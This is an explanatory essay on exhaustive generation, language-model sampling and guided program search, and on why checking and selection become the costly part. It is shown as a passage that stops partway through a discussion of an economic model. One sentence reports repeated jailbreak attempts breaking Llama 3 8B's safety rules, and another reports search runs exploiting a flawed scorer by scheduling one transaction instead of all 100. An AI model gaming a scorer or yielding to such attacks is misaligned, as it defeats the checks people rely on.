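# Exhaustive generation and the shift of value from producing content to selecting and verifying it

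## What exhaustive generation is and why checking becomes scarce

Exhaustive generation means producing every item in a defined space of possibilities, such as every four-digit code, every melody of a given length on a given scale, or every string of letters up to some limit. More loosely, it means producing enough items to cover most of the space. Computers have done the strict kind for decades when the space was small. The looser kind became common with language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Anyone with an account can now generate a hundred essays, proofs, programs or hypotheses in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out which of them are good. Fiction writers described this problem well before engineers faced it.

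### A library with everything in it

Jorge Luis Borges, in *The Library of Babel* (1941), described a universe of hexagonal rooms whose shelves hold every possible 410-page book in an alphabet of twenty-five symbols. The number of books is finite but too large to picture. They include a detailed history of the future, a translation of every book into every language, and the library's true catalogue, as well as a proof that this catalogue is false and many thousands of false catalogues.

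The librarians are wildly happy when they learn that their library is complete, since the answer to every problem must be in some room, but they later despair. Pilgrims hunt for the book that justifies their own lives, though the narrator says the chance of finding it is zero. One sect gives up searching and tries to compose the great books by shuffling symbols at random. Another, the Purifiers, destroys the books it judges worthless, but this makes no difference because every lost book has several hundred thousand near-copies that differ by a letter or a comma. Someone proposes finding book A by consulting book B, which gives A's position, finding B by consulting C, and so on without end.

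Borges had taken the idea from his own essay *La Biblioteca Total*, which he put together in 1939 while working in a small municipal library in Buenos Aires, according to The New York Sun's *A Universe of Books*. The essay credits the German writer Kurd Lasswitz with setting the idea out first. In Lasswitz's *Die Universalbibliothek* (1904), a mathematics professor tells a magazine editor, Burkel, over beer that all possible literature must fit into a finite number of volumes, and works out how many. With a hundred different characters and a million character positions per volume, the count is 100 to the millionth power, or a one followed by two million zeros. Burkel is delighted at first, since a publisher who owned such a library could do without authors. By the end he declines to subscribe, because faced with millions of contradictory histories of the German Empire in the twentieth century,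 he says, he could just as easily read the historians.

The professor in the story concludes that people should write the volume they need themselves instead of searching the library for it. Borges read the story as a plea to build the library by machine and so do away with intelligence. Erik Born, who translated the story into English, objects that its point is the opposite, and the professor's conclusion supports him.

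*One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017), a work on how learners acquire the structure of language, observes that a library of every possible book contains "essentially no information at all", because the whole is much easier to describe than a typical book in it. One sentence is enough to describe Lasswitz's library as every arrangement of a hundred characters in a million positions. Singling out one volume, however, takes a shelf number of two million digits. Two digits are exactly enough to identify one character out of a hundred, so the shelf number is the book itself in another notation, and anyone who can write it down has already written the book. Generating every book therefore saves no work, because selecting one takes as much work as writing it.

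### From candidate to accepted work

A *generator* is any process that produces candidates, from a program that lists combinations to a language model. A *candidate* is a melody, proof, molecule, report, program or other item whose quality has not yet been established. *Selection* is choosing which candidates to keep, examine further or present to others. *Verification*, or checking, is finding out whether a candidate meets a stated standard, such as being correct, safe or effective. A user may also need the candidate's *provenance*, which is evidence of who or what made it, when, and how it has since been altered. The last step is *acceptance*, as when an editor prints an article, a programmer merges code or a regulator licenses a drug, after which other people build on the result. The order of the earlier steps can vary. A court may want to know where a document came from before anyone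 reads it, and a quick automatic check may throw out most candidates before a person selects among the rest.

Checking a text requires access to the *ground truth*, the facts it is checked against, and that access varies widely even among the volumes that Lasswitz's characters mention. One begins as a table of logarithms. The professor remarks that nobody knows whether it is correct, though a reader could check it by recomputing the entries, which is the work the table was meant to save. Another is the railway timetable, which can't be confirmed by calculation, so the reader has to ask the railway or watch the trains. A third is a lost work of Tacitus. A historian who found the right volume couldn't recognise it, because no original survives for comparison.

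The Tacitus volume also shows how easily people confuse three questions: whether an item is correct, whether it is worth having, and where it came from. Even if the volume matched the lost original letter for letter, it would not be testimony about Rome, because historians trust Tacitus for what he was in a position to know, and the volume was produced by chance. Provenance matters most when readers cannot check a text directly and must rely on its source, though it matters for other reasons too. Burkel learns that the library must contain libels of every kind over his own signature, enough to keep him in prison for more than a lifetime. But a signature in the library is worthless as evidence of authorship, because every text there also appears under Goethe's name and everybody else's.

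A result can also be correct without being worth having. A machine can produce endless correct theorems by adding one to different numbers, but no journal would publish them. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *Mathematical Creation* (1908), wrote that anyone could make new combinations of known mathematical entities, but that these would be infinite in number and most of them "absolutely without interest". He thought the facts worth studying were those that reveal an unsuspected kinship between other facts long known. He also noticed that an idea could be appealing but false. Ideas that came to him with a feeling of complete certainty sometimes failed when he tried to write out the proof, and the false ones would nearly always have been elegant had they been true. His taste was a good guide to what was worth checking, but he still had to check it. Correctness hardly applies to a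 melody or a poem, but people can still ask how good it is and where it came from.

### How a language model produces candidates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text, until the draw produces a marker for the end. Engineers call this sampling. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of everything before it:

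P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose, for example, that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to Canberra, 0.15 to Sydney and 0.05 to everything else. Ten samples will contain Canberra about eight times and Sydney once or twice, in equally well-formed sentences. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At the lowest setting it always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give much the same text.

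Once a model is trained, generating another sample costs little. Training, the long computation that sets the model's internal numbers, is the expensive part, and it is finished before anyone draws the first sample. Each new candidate then takes only the machine time to run the model once per token, with no further writing by a person, and a data centre can generate thousands of candidates in parallel. Tasks on which a model works for hours and calls other programs cost more, but the extra cost is still mostly for machine time.

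A program that lists every combination, by contrast, goes through the space in a fixed order, produces each item once, and stops, so its owner knows that nothing is missing. The programmers of the All the Music project generated short melodies this way. Sampling offers no such guarantee, since it keeps returning to likely texts and may never produce an unlikely one, however long it runs. But it produces meaningful text immediately. *The Infinite Index* (2022), a work on searching with image-generating models, compares generative models to an index and search engine for the Library of Babel. The user enters a short phrase, and the model returns a matching document. In terms of Lasswitz's shelf numbers, the user's prompt supplies a few of the digits, the model fills in most of the others from the regularities of human writing, and chance determines the rest.

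An ordinary index leads to books that somebody wrote and, with luck, somebody checked, but nobody has written or checked a language model's sample. This changes the work of checking more than the number of candidates does. Almost every book in Borges's library can be rejected at a glance. When Burkel says that he could quickly throw out the empty volumes, the professor answers that the worst begins with "a seemingly rational volume", which opens like *Faust* and goes wrong some pages in. Almost everything a good language model produces is seemingly rational in this way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that training teaches a model to generate probable sequences of tokens, which does not inherently limit it to claims that are true, or even to claims that occur in its sources. Its example is Galactica, a model trained on some 48 million scientific papers and related texts,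 which generated authoritative-sounding falsehoods and references to papers that did not exist. Developers have since added training on problems with checkable answers, which makes correct answers more likely, but the output is still sampled and its errors read as smoothly as its correct answers.

### The thesis and its rivals

The economist Herbert Simon stated the general principle in a 1971 essay: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in *Economics of Information Overload*, Conversable Economist blog, 2015). If machines make candidates nearly free but a competent person still needs minutes to check each one, that person's time becomes the limit on how much usable work is produced.

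Spending less time on each item does not solve this problem. Suppose a reviewer has time to check twenty randomly chosen claims in a report that contains exactly one false claim. If the report makes a hundred claims, the reviewer will miss the false one 80% of the time. If it makes a thousand, the reviewer will miss it 98% of the time. The reviewer can still use the twenty checks to roughly estimate the overall error rate, but can no longer certify the whole report. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about AI-generated reference works.

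In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the most explicit case that value moves to checking as checking becomes scarce. They argue that the cost of automating any measurable task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which do not grow as fast. They expect a widening "measurability gap" between the share of tasks that AI agents can do cheaply and the share whose results people can afford to verify. Income should then move from production towards whatever stays scarce: ground truth good enough to check against, reliable provenance, and the willingness to insure outcomes. In their acknowledgements, they divide their own work in the same way, thanking four chatbots for the execution and reserving intent and verification for themselves.

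Scarce work is not always well paid. People don't hire someone to check a birthday poem, because errors in it matter little. Where errors do matter, buyers who can't tell checked goods from unchecked ones have no reason to pay more for the checked ones. Catalini and colleagues expect that firms will often find it profitable to deploy unverified systems and let others bear the damage. In such a market, checking would be the bottleneck but still earn little, unless liability rules or reputation made sellers bear the cost of errors. It could therefore be true that checking grows scarce but false that value moves to it, or the reverse.

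One rival view is that better generators will reduce the need for selection. Poincaré made a similar point about invention. He wrote that to invent is to choose, but he added that the word was not quite exact, because it suggests a buyer examining samples one by one, and an inventor would have too many to examine in a lifetime. He thought that sterile combinations never enter the inventor's mind, and that the inventor's true work is to eliminate useless combinations "or rather to avoid the trouble of making them". If a model's first answer were nearly always good, there would be little left to select and little demand for businesses that sort its output.

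Poincaré suspected that the unconscious mind blindly forms great numbers of combinations, and that a sense of mathematical beauty lets only the harmonious ones through. If so, selection still happens, but inside the generator, where it takes no effort from the user. Verification is harder to move there. Poincaré insisted on checking even the inspirations he felt surest of, because he had found that ideas that came to him half asleep in bed were especially likely to be wrong. And a user who proposes to skip the check because the generator is right 999 times in a thousand can know that figure only because somebody checked its output on similar cases.

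The other rival view is that AI will make checking easy as well. Poincaré's account of mathematical choice suggests an objection. He wrote that the rules guiding a mathematician's choice "are felt rather than formulated", and he could not imagine a sieve that applied them mechanically. This is a strong objection to any machine that needs its rules written out, but a weaker one to a model that learns from examples, since nobody has to formulate the rules for it. For some standards, the rules are also fully explicit. When a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step.

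Where no such program exists, the cheap checker is likely to be another language model. Catalini and colleagues object that AI verifying AI produces false confidence because the two share blind spots. How serious this problem is depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose one candidate in ten is wrong and the checker misses one error in ten. If it misses errors at random, about one candidate in a hundred is wrong and still gets through. If instead the checker makes all the same mistakes as the generator, every wrong candidate gets through, and the user now believes they have been verified. A checker trained on much the same text as the generator could fall anywhere between those two results, and finding out where requires ground truth that came from neither model.

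## Deciding how much of a space of possibilities to generate

Someone looking for a good candidate in a space of possibilities can list the whole space, draw samples from a generator that favours good candidates, or run a guided search, which uses the scores of earlier candidates to help decide what to try next. A full list is feasible only when the space is small, and a short calculation usually shows whether it is small enough.

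### Counting the candidates

If a candidate has n positions and each position can hold any of k symbols, the space holds kⁿ candidates. The All the Music project is a good case to work through because its makers really did list a whole space. As Creative Commons' *Open Minds Podcast* (2022) recounts, the musicians and programmers Damien Riehl and Noah Rubin wanted to generate every possible melody and give the results to the public, in the hope of protecting songwriters from lawsuits over accidental copying. Their program writes each melody to a MIDI file, a format that stores notes instead of sound. One of their sets uses the eight pitches of a major scale, counting the top note, in twelve positions. That makes 8¹² melodies. All the Music's *FAQs* give the program's speed as 300,000 items a second, from which the running times follow:

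| Pitches | Positions | Melodies | Time at 300,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 68,719,476,736 | 64 hours |
| 13 | 10 | 137,858,491,849 | 5 days |
| 12 | 12 | 8.9 trillion | 344 days |
| 8 | 24 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 500 million years |

The top two rows are sets the project chose to generate. Going from eight pitches to twelve makes the run about 130 times as long, but doubling the length of the melody squares the number of melodies. Faster computers help little, since with eight pitches, a computer eight times as fast can add only one note in the same time. Borges's library is far larger. Each book has 410 pages of forty lines with about eighty characters a line, or 1,312,000 characters, so there are 25^1,312,000 books. That number has about 1.8 million digits. At the melody program's speed, printing them all would take a number of years with only thirteen fewer digits.

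A full list can still be the right choice in science. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) covers all 9 billion single-letter changes to the human genome, which has about three billion letters that can each change to three others. Anyone could list these changes, but the atlas is valuable because it predicts the molecular effect of each one. The same approach would fail for changes to two letters at once, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ of them.

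### Why a complete list carries almost no information

Lasswitz's shelf numbers were as long as his books, and a file number in the melody catalogue is as long as the melody it identifies. Picking one of eight pitches takes three bits, or three yes-or-no choices, so a twelve-note melody takes 36 bits. The catalogue holds 2³⁶ melodies, so a file number also takes 36 bits. An address in Borges's library takes about 6.1 million bits.

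All the Music points out that its catalogue covers even more music if users join files end to end. Any 24-note melody is indeed a pair of 12-note files, so users can assemble one without waiting the 500 million years it would take to generate them all. But choosing the two files takes 72 bits, the same as writing down the 24 notes, so the catalogue contributes nothing.

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure in 1965 that makes the point general. The Kolmogorov complexity of an item, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the item and stops. A program that prints every melody needs only a few lines of code, so the whole catalogue has very low complexity. To print one particular melody, a program can generate the catalogue and stop at a given file number, so for a list of N items

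K(x) ≤ K(list) + log₂ N + a small constant.

Most items have no description much shorter than their file number. There are 2³⁶ melodies but fewer than 2²⁶ programs shorter than 26 bits, so fewer than one melody in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its 36-bit file number. Nearly all the information about a typical item therefore comes from the log₂ N bits that select it.

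However, the items people want are often not typical. A melody that repeats a phrase three times has a shorter description than a random one, and so does a proof that uses the same trick throughout. A generator can exploit such regularities by making items that have them more likely. If it produces the wanted item with probability p, the user needs about 1/p samples on average to get it, and picking it out takes log₂(1/p) bits. Finding one particular melody by drawing at random from the melody catalogue would take about 69 billion samples. Each bit of information the generator has about the target halves that number.

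Leonid Levin described the limiting case in 1973, a universal search that assumes only that short programs are more likely to be useful. It runs all programs side by side, gives a program of ℓ bits a share of about 2^−ℓ of the computing time, and checks everything they print until something passes, so it depends entirely on a reliable check. If some ℓ-bit program solves the problem in t steps, including the check, Levin's search succeeds within roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ does not grow with the size of the problem, so in theory the method is nearly as good as the best possible program. In practice, the factor is about 10³⁰ for a program of just 100 bits, or about twelve characters of code. Language models are useful here because they give a sensible program of several hundred characters a far higher probability than its length alone would.

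### Sampling until a good candidate appears

If each sample is good with probability p, and the samples are independent, then all N of them are bad with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Coverage, the probability that at least one is good, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each sample has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, coverage (the chance that at least one sample succeeds) is 63% with 100 samples and 95% with 300. As a rule of thumb, 95% coverage takes about 3/p samples.

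In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this on mathematics and coding problems in *Large Language Monkeys*, drawing many samples for each problem. Average coverage kept climbing as the number of samples grew over several orders of magnitude, but much more slowly than the formula suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The formula held for each problem, with failures falling exponentially. The average across problems followed a power law because a few problems had extremely low success rates and remained unsolved long after the others.

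The effect can be large. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Its average success rate is about 25%, from which the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten samples. Real coverage is about 50%, because the model has solved nearly all of the easy problems but almost none of the hard ones. Even a thousand samples raise it to only about 82%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, proved that the formula, applied to an average success rate, always overestimates coverage when difficulty varies. They also showed that coverage levels off below 100% if the model never solves some of the problems.

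How quickly additional samples solve the remaining problems depends on how many of the problems are very hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, the share still unsolved after k samples shrinks in proportion to k^−α. With α at 0.3, halving that share takes about ten times as many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the converse, that a power law in coverage implies this distribution of hard problems. In their data, Llama 3 8B showed no power law when attackers repeatedly tried to make it break its safety rules, because every attack prompt succeeded within the allotted attempts and no hard cases remained.

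A planner who looks only at the average success rate in a pilot run with a few samples per problem can be badly misled. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the spread of success rates and extrapolated from it. On synthetic data, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing than fitting the coverage curve directly. Its forecast still depends on a guess about the problems the pilot never solved, and those problems determine the outcome of a long run.

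If a small model solves most problems at least occasionally, sampling it repeatedly can replace using a larger model. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) eight attempts at each task and a model with 32 billion one attempt. They used some tests to choose among the attempts and separate tests to score the result. The small model scored 77.8% against the larger model's 77.9% on one benchmark and beat it on the other three by 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points. A model with 3 billion parameters and eight attempts lost to the 32-billion-parameter model on two of the four. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, part of the remaining failure was that even a large number of samples included no correct program.

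These gains also require a way to recognise a correct candidate. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that taking the most common answer instead of checking candidates stopped improving results at around 128 samples.

### Searching under the guidance of a score

Independent sampling makes no use of the information in failed attempts. If a program can score each candidate, the generator can base new candidates on the better ones. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2024, did this with a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The task is to join fifty points with as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary local search starts from a random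 graph, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score.

FunSearch searches among programs that build graphs. It starts with a simple program and has a language model write variants. It then runs each variant, scores the resulting graph, and puts some of the best programs into the prompt for the next round. A call to a language model takes far more compute than moving a line in a graph, but the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues suggest this is because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, which makes them simple by Kolmogorov's measure. The mediocre graphs on which a local search gets stuck are far more numerous and may have no short description.

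FunSearch changed functions of ten to twenty lines and used millions of samples from small models. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines, uses stronger models with more feedback in the prompt, and needs only thousands of samples. It doesn't necessarily try fewer candidates, though, because each sample can be a program that searches for a construction. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve this way. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and it may try millions of candidates in that time.

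In its first published tests, AlphaEvolve improved the best known result on about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems, according to *AgentDiscover* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues then tested it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most, improved on several and fell short on others. For one inequality, they beat the published bound for a few dollars using a cheap model, which needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder problem, which involves finding small point sets in finite geometry called Nikodym sets, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

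On the same problem, AlphaEvolve found only fairly large sets without help. When the team told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the stated size. The team took up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. The scientists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They probably needed longer because new scientific problems often lack the clear score that usually comes with a published mathematical problem.

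Much of the later research is about how much of this machinery is necessary. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten records on Packomania, a public table of the best known circle packings, for $28. The whole system is one Python script that makes one model call per round and keeps no database of earlier programs. Other projects give the model more control over the search. In AgentDiscover, an AI agent decides what to try next. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy and chemistry.

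*Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reduce the work of searching. The system records every attempt with its score, then tests new search strategies by replaying the record instead of generating and scoring the candidates again. On one statistical computing task, it used up to 162 times fewer agent calls than a competing system. But a replay can only return attempts from earlier searches, so the system must still run new searches to explore the rest of the space.

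*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of sampling and searching. Each method had the same budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, about four dollars, on forty programming-contest problems.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, never revised | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, which shows the model an archive of earlier programs | 27 | 1402 |
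| Short chains of revisions, each from scratch | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve: short chains, mostly from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |

Revising a program using its test results helped more than generating more programs or keeping an archive of old ones. The archive took up almost half of each prompt that included it, which left ShinkaEvolve with fewer programs to test. The gap between the last two rows is too small to mean anything. Xu and colleagues ran their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve from a blank start, whereas the published runs on these contests started from good programs, so the comparison may understate its performance. With detailed feedback (error messages and results for each test case), the model fully repaired a partly failing program on the next try 52% of the time, compared with 36% without it.

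Anyone running a search must also choose between many short runs and a few long ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search methods forty times each, for 200 rounds, on five tasks. On one task, with a tenth of the full budget, the best split was four runs of 196 rounds for one method and 36 runs of 22 rounds for another. The researchers know of no way to predict the best split without trying several. On a different task, the method that came last with a single run came first with forty, so published rankings based on one run per method deserve little trust.

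### Recognising a wrong choice

Repetition is the easiest warning sign to measure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the share of samples whose item has appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next sample will be new. If only 20 of 1,000 samples are items that appeared once, that chance is about 2%, and the user should change the prompt or the generator before producing more. Repetition is harder to see in guided searches. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs and found that about 30% of the lines of code added during a search were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. Most of each run's budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

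Separate searches may converge on the same result. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, four systems built on very different models all scored 2.635983 on the same circle-packing problem. This may be the best possible packing, or all four may have missed a better one for the same reason. Running a fifth system of the same kind is unlikely to show which.

A full list necessarily contains many near-misses. All the Music, for example, reports that at least 8,192 of its files contain the melody disputed in a lawsuit over Katy Perry's song "Dark Horse". In a guided search, however, many near-misses can mean that the score is too coarse to show which is closest, which calls for a finer score. Georgiev and colleagues had this problem when looking for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They could have counted the touching pairs, but a score based on the distances between cylinders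 gave faster and better results because it rewards changes that bring two cylinders closer before they touch.

A space that is too narrow gives no such warning, because the program still finishes with a complete list. The blog TechnoLlama tested the melody catalogue by looking up three favourite songs. The Cure's "Lovesong" probably fits into eight pitches and twelve positions. Depeche Mode's "Strangelove" does not, because its tune has an essential rise on the fifteenth beat, and The Cure's "Friday I'm in Love" is too complex. The blogger suggested sixteen pitches and sixteen positions, which would take almost two million years to generate at the project's speed. Checking whether a few known good items fall inside the space takes minutes and is best done before the run.

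A space can also be so wide that the search finds something nobody wanted. One task in Oved and colleagues' experiment was to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as early as possible. The scoring program did not check that a schedule included all 100. Two of the forty runs of one method found programs that scheduled only one transaction, and these programs scored about four times as high as any earlier result.

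## Working out what generation and checking cost

Longer runs and better search methods turn up more good candidates, but finding them among the rest costs money. That cost depends mostly on three numbers: the cost of generating one candidate, the cost of checking it, and the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are good.

### The price of one good result

Suppose a team checks every candidate and its check makes no mistakes. With a base rate of b, the team goes through 1/b candidates on average for each good one. If it pays g to generate a candidate and c to check it, then

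cost per good result = (g + c) / b.

Say a person drafts each candidate for $200, an expert checks it for $40, and one candidate in fifty is good. One good result then costs $240 × 50, or $12,000. If a language model drafts candidates of the same quality for 20 cents each, the cost falls to $40.20 × 50, or $2,010. Checking now makes up 99.5% of the bill, up from 17%, and making generation cheaper still hardly helps:

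| Further change | Cost per good result |
|---|---|
| None | $2,010 |
| Generation becomes free | $2,000 |
| The check costs half as much | $1,010 |
| The base rate doubles | $1,005 |

Making the generator more accurate can therefore still save money when making it cheaper would save almost nothing. The team could pay $40.40 per candidate, about 200 times the current price, for a model that is right twice as often, and still break even. But if the 20-cent model produced one good candidate in 300 instead of one in 50, each good result would cost $12,060, slightly more than when people did the drafting.

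Checking's share of the cost rises almost sixfold in this example, but the experts still earn $2,000 per good result. The $9,990 saving goes to customers if competition pushes the price down. Otherwise, the firm keeps it. The experts earn more only if cheaper results bring in more orders or if experts are scarce enough to charge more.

Good results may well be scarce. An expert who takes half an hour to check each candidate can check sixteen in an eight-hour day and finds a good one about every three days, no matter how many the generator produces.

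### Attention, judgement and ranked tests

In a 1971 essay, Simon argued that abundant information makes attention scarce, and that most of the cost of information falls on the people who receive it. He suggested that his friends work out what The New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions. In passages that Conversable Economist reprints, he also wrote that adding a computer or a new department saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that rule, a model that writes fifty reports for a manager adds to the manager's work, while one that reads fifty reports and forwards the best one reduces it.

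Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) presents a theory of economic growth based on a similar limit. He modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, as when an agricultural station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. A station with 100 varieties can try 4,950 pairings, and one with 200 can try 19,900. If the station has room to grow only fifty crosses a year, the extra varieties give it more pairings to choose from but no more results. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating ideas than by processing an abundance of them into usable form. That limit is broader than Simon's, since making an idea usable can take land, laboratories and money as well as attention.

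Someone must also decide what a good result is worth. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) call this judgement, which means working out the payoff in each situation that might arise. A forecast may give a fruit grower a 30% chance of frost, but the grower still has to work out what the crop is worth and what it costs to protect. They found that prediction and judgement are complements, so better prediction makes judgement more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex settings, the effect depends heavily on whether better predictions let a machine make the decision by itself.

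Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others. They also found that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them. Judgement alone may therefore be an insecure way to earn a living.

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) deals with the order of the checks. It describes a researcher with a predictive model that gives each candidate, such as a drug molecule, a probability of success. The researcher tests the candidates from most to least likely and stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's probability of success times the value of a success is less than the cost of a test. If a success is worth $10,000 and a test costs $40, the researcher gives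 up when the next candidate's chance falls below 0.4%.

Ranking lowers the cost per good result in the $2,010 example because the team no longer checks every candidate. Suppose it generates 1,000 candidates for $200, of which twenty are good, and a predictive model puts ten of those twenty in its top fifty. Checking only the top fifty costs $2,000, so each good result costs $220. Cheap generation now matters a great deal, because the team pays for 950 candidates that it discards unchecked, including ten good ones. If each candidate cost $200 to generate instead of 20 cents, each good result would cost $20,200.

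In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *Superhuman Science* (2022), better prediction can increase or decrease the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. The value of a success can be enough to determine which happens. For example, a check might cost $40 and each candidate might have a one-in-fifty chance of success. If a success is worth $10,000, checking is already worthwhile, and a model that finds candidates with a one-in-five chance cuts the average number of checks per success from fifty to five. If a success is worth only $1,000, a check returns $20 on average, so nobody tests until a model finds one-in-five candidates and raises the average return to $200.

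The 2023 model also covers how researchers run their tests. Running many at once saves time, but testing one after another lets the researcher stop at the first success. Faster tests therefore favour testing in sequence. Agrawal and his co-authors warn that a field can get stuck with slow tests run in parallel even when fast tests run in sequence would be better for society. They add that tests produce data for improving the predictions, though records of failed tests often stay in experimenters' notebooks. In the cost formula, checks can therefore raise the base rate for later searches, but only if somebody shares the failures.

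### Two cost curves and four zones of work

Catalini and colleagues extend the argument from one search to a whole economy. Their model gives each task i a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

c_A(i) = Hᵢ / [K × (A + P)]

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

In the first formula, Hᵢ is the number of subtle, hard-to-measure variables the task depends on. K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is private knowledge such as a firm's own records. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task.

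In the second formula, w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's stock of experience, and t(i) is the feedback latency, the time it takes to learn the truth about a result. This ranges from milliseconds for an error a compiler can catch to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues use the whole delay, not just the working time, because whoever approves the investment remains responsible for it until the outcome is known.

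More experienced experts check faster, but each check may still cost more. For instance, if pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, so each check costs 41% more.

A firm automates a task if c_A is below the wage, and can afford to verify the result if c_H is below its verification budget, B, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two conditions divide all work into four zones:

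| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can do 60 cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 35 are in both groups. The verifiable share is 35%, and the measurability gap is 60 minus 50, or 10 percentage points. But the Runaway Risk Zone holds 25 tasks, because agents can't cheaply do 15 of the 50 verifiable tasks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative while some tasks remain in that zone. They use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure that becomes exact when agents can do every task cheaply.

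The gap widens in the model because computing power appears only in the formula for automation. In the simplified version, doubling computing power doubles the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply, up to 100%. The share of work that can be verified grows only with more experience, faster feedback, lower wages for experts or larger budgets. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink, because automation takes away the routine work that junior staff learn from. They recommend tools that reveal errors sooner, simulated practice for people who check work, and liability rules that would make firms willing to spend more on verification.

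Only verified work by agents adds to production in the model. Unverified work can cause a loss that Catalini and colleagues call the "Trojan Horse" externality:

loss = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of agent work.

Alignment here measures how closely agents follow people's intentions, on a scale from zero to one. The loss uses up resources that could have gone to consumption or investment, while the output that caused it looks sound. One example is a program that passes all its tests but depends on a vulnerable component, which does no visible damage until something triggers it.

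### What the model takes for granted

Human checking is scarce partly by definition. Once people automate a check, such as a test that runs on every new version of a program, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead of verification. They use "verification" only for checks that nobody has managed to automate, so it always needs human time. They recognise that some results, including mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to produce. They also allow for AI systems that check other AI systems, at a cost that falls with computing power, but they assume a large penalty for shared errors instead of estimating one. How fast the gap widens in practice depends on how quickly work moves from human to automatic checking, and the model has no equation for that.

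In the model, unverified agents also add nothing to output, even if alignment is perfect and the loss is zero. In practice, skipping the check is often sensible. If 98 results in 100 are good and a bad one costs $500 to fix, using them unchecked loses $10 per result on average, much less than a $40 check. The model omits the base rate as well. Its cost of verifying a task is the same however reliable the agent is, whereas in the cost formula, a generator that is right twice as often halves the cost.

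Even the movement of income towards checking does not follow from the production formula. Catalini and colleagues combine human steering and checking with measurable work, done by people or by verified agents, as follows:

effective labour = (steering and checking)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α.

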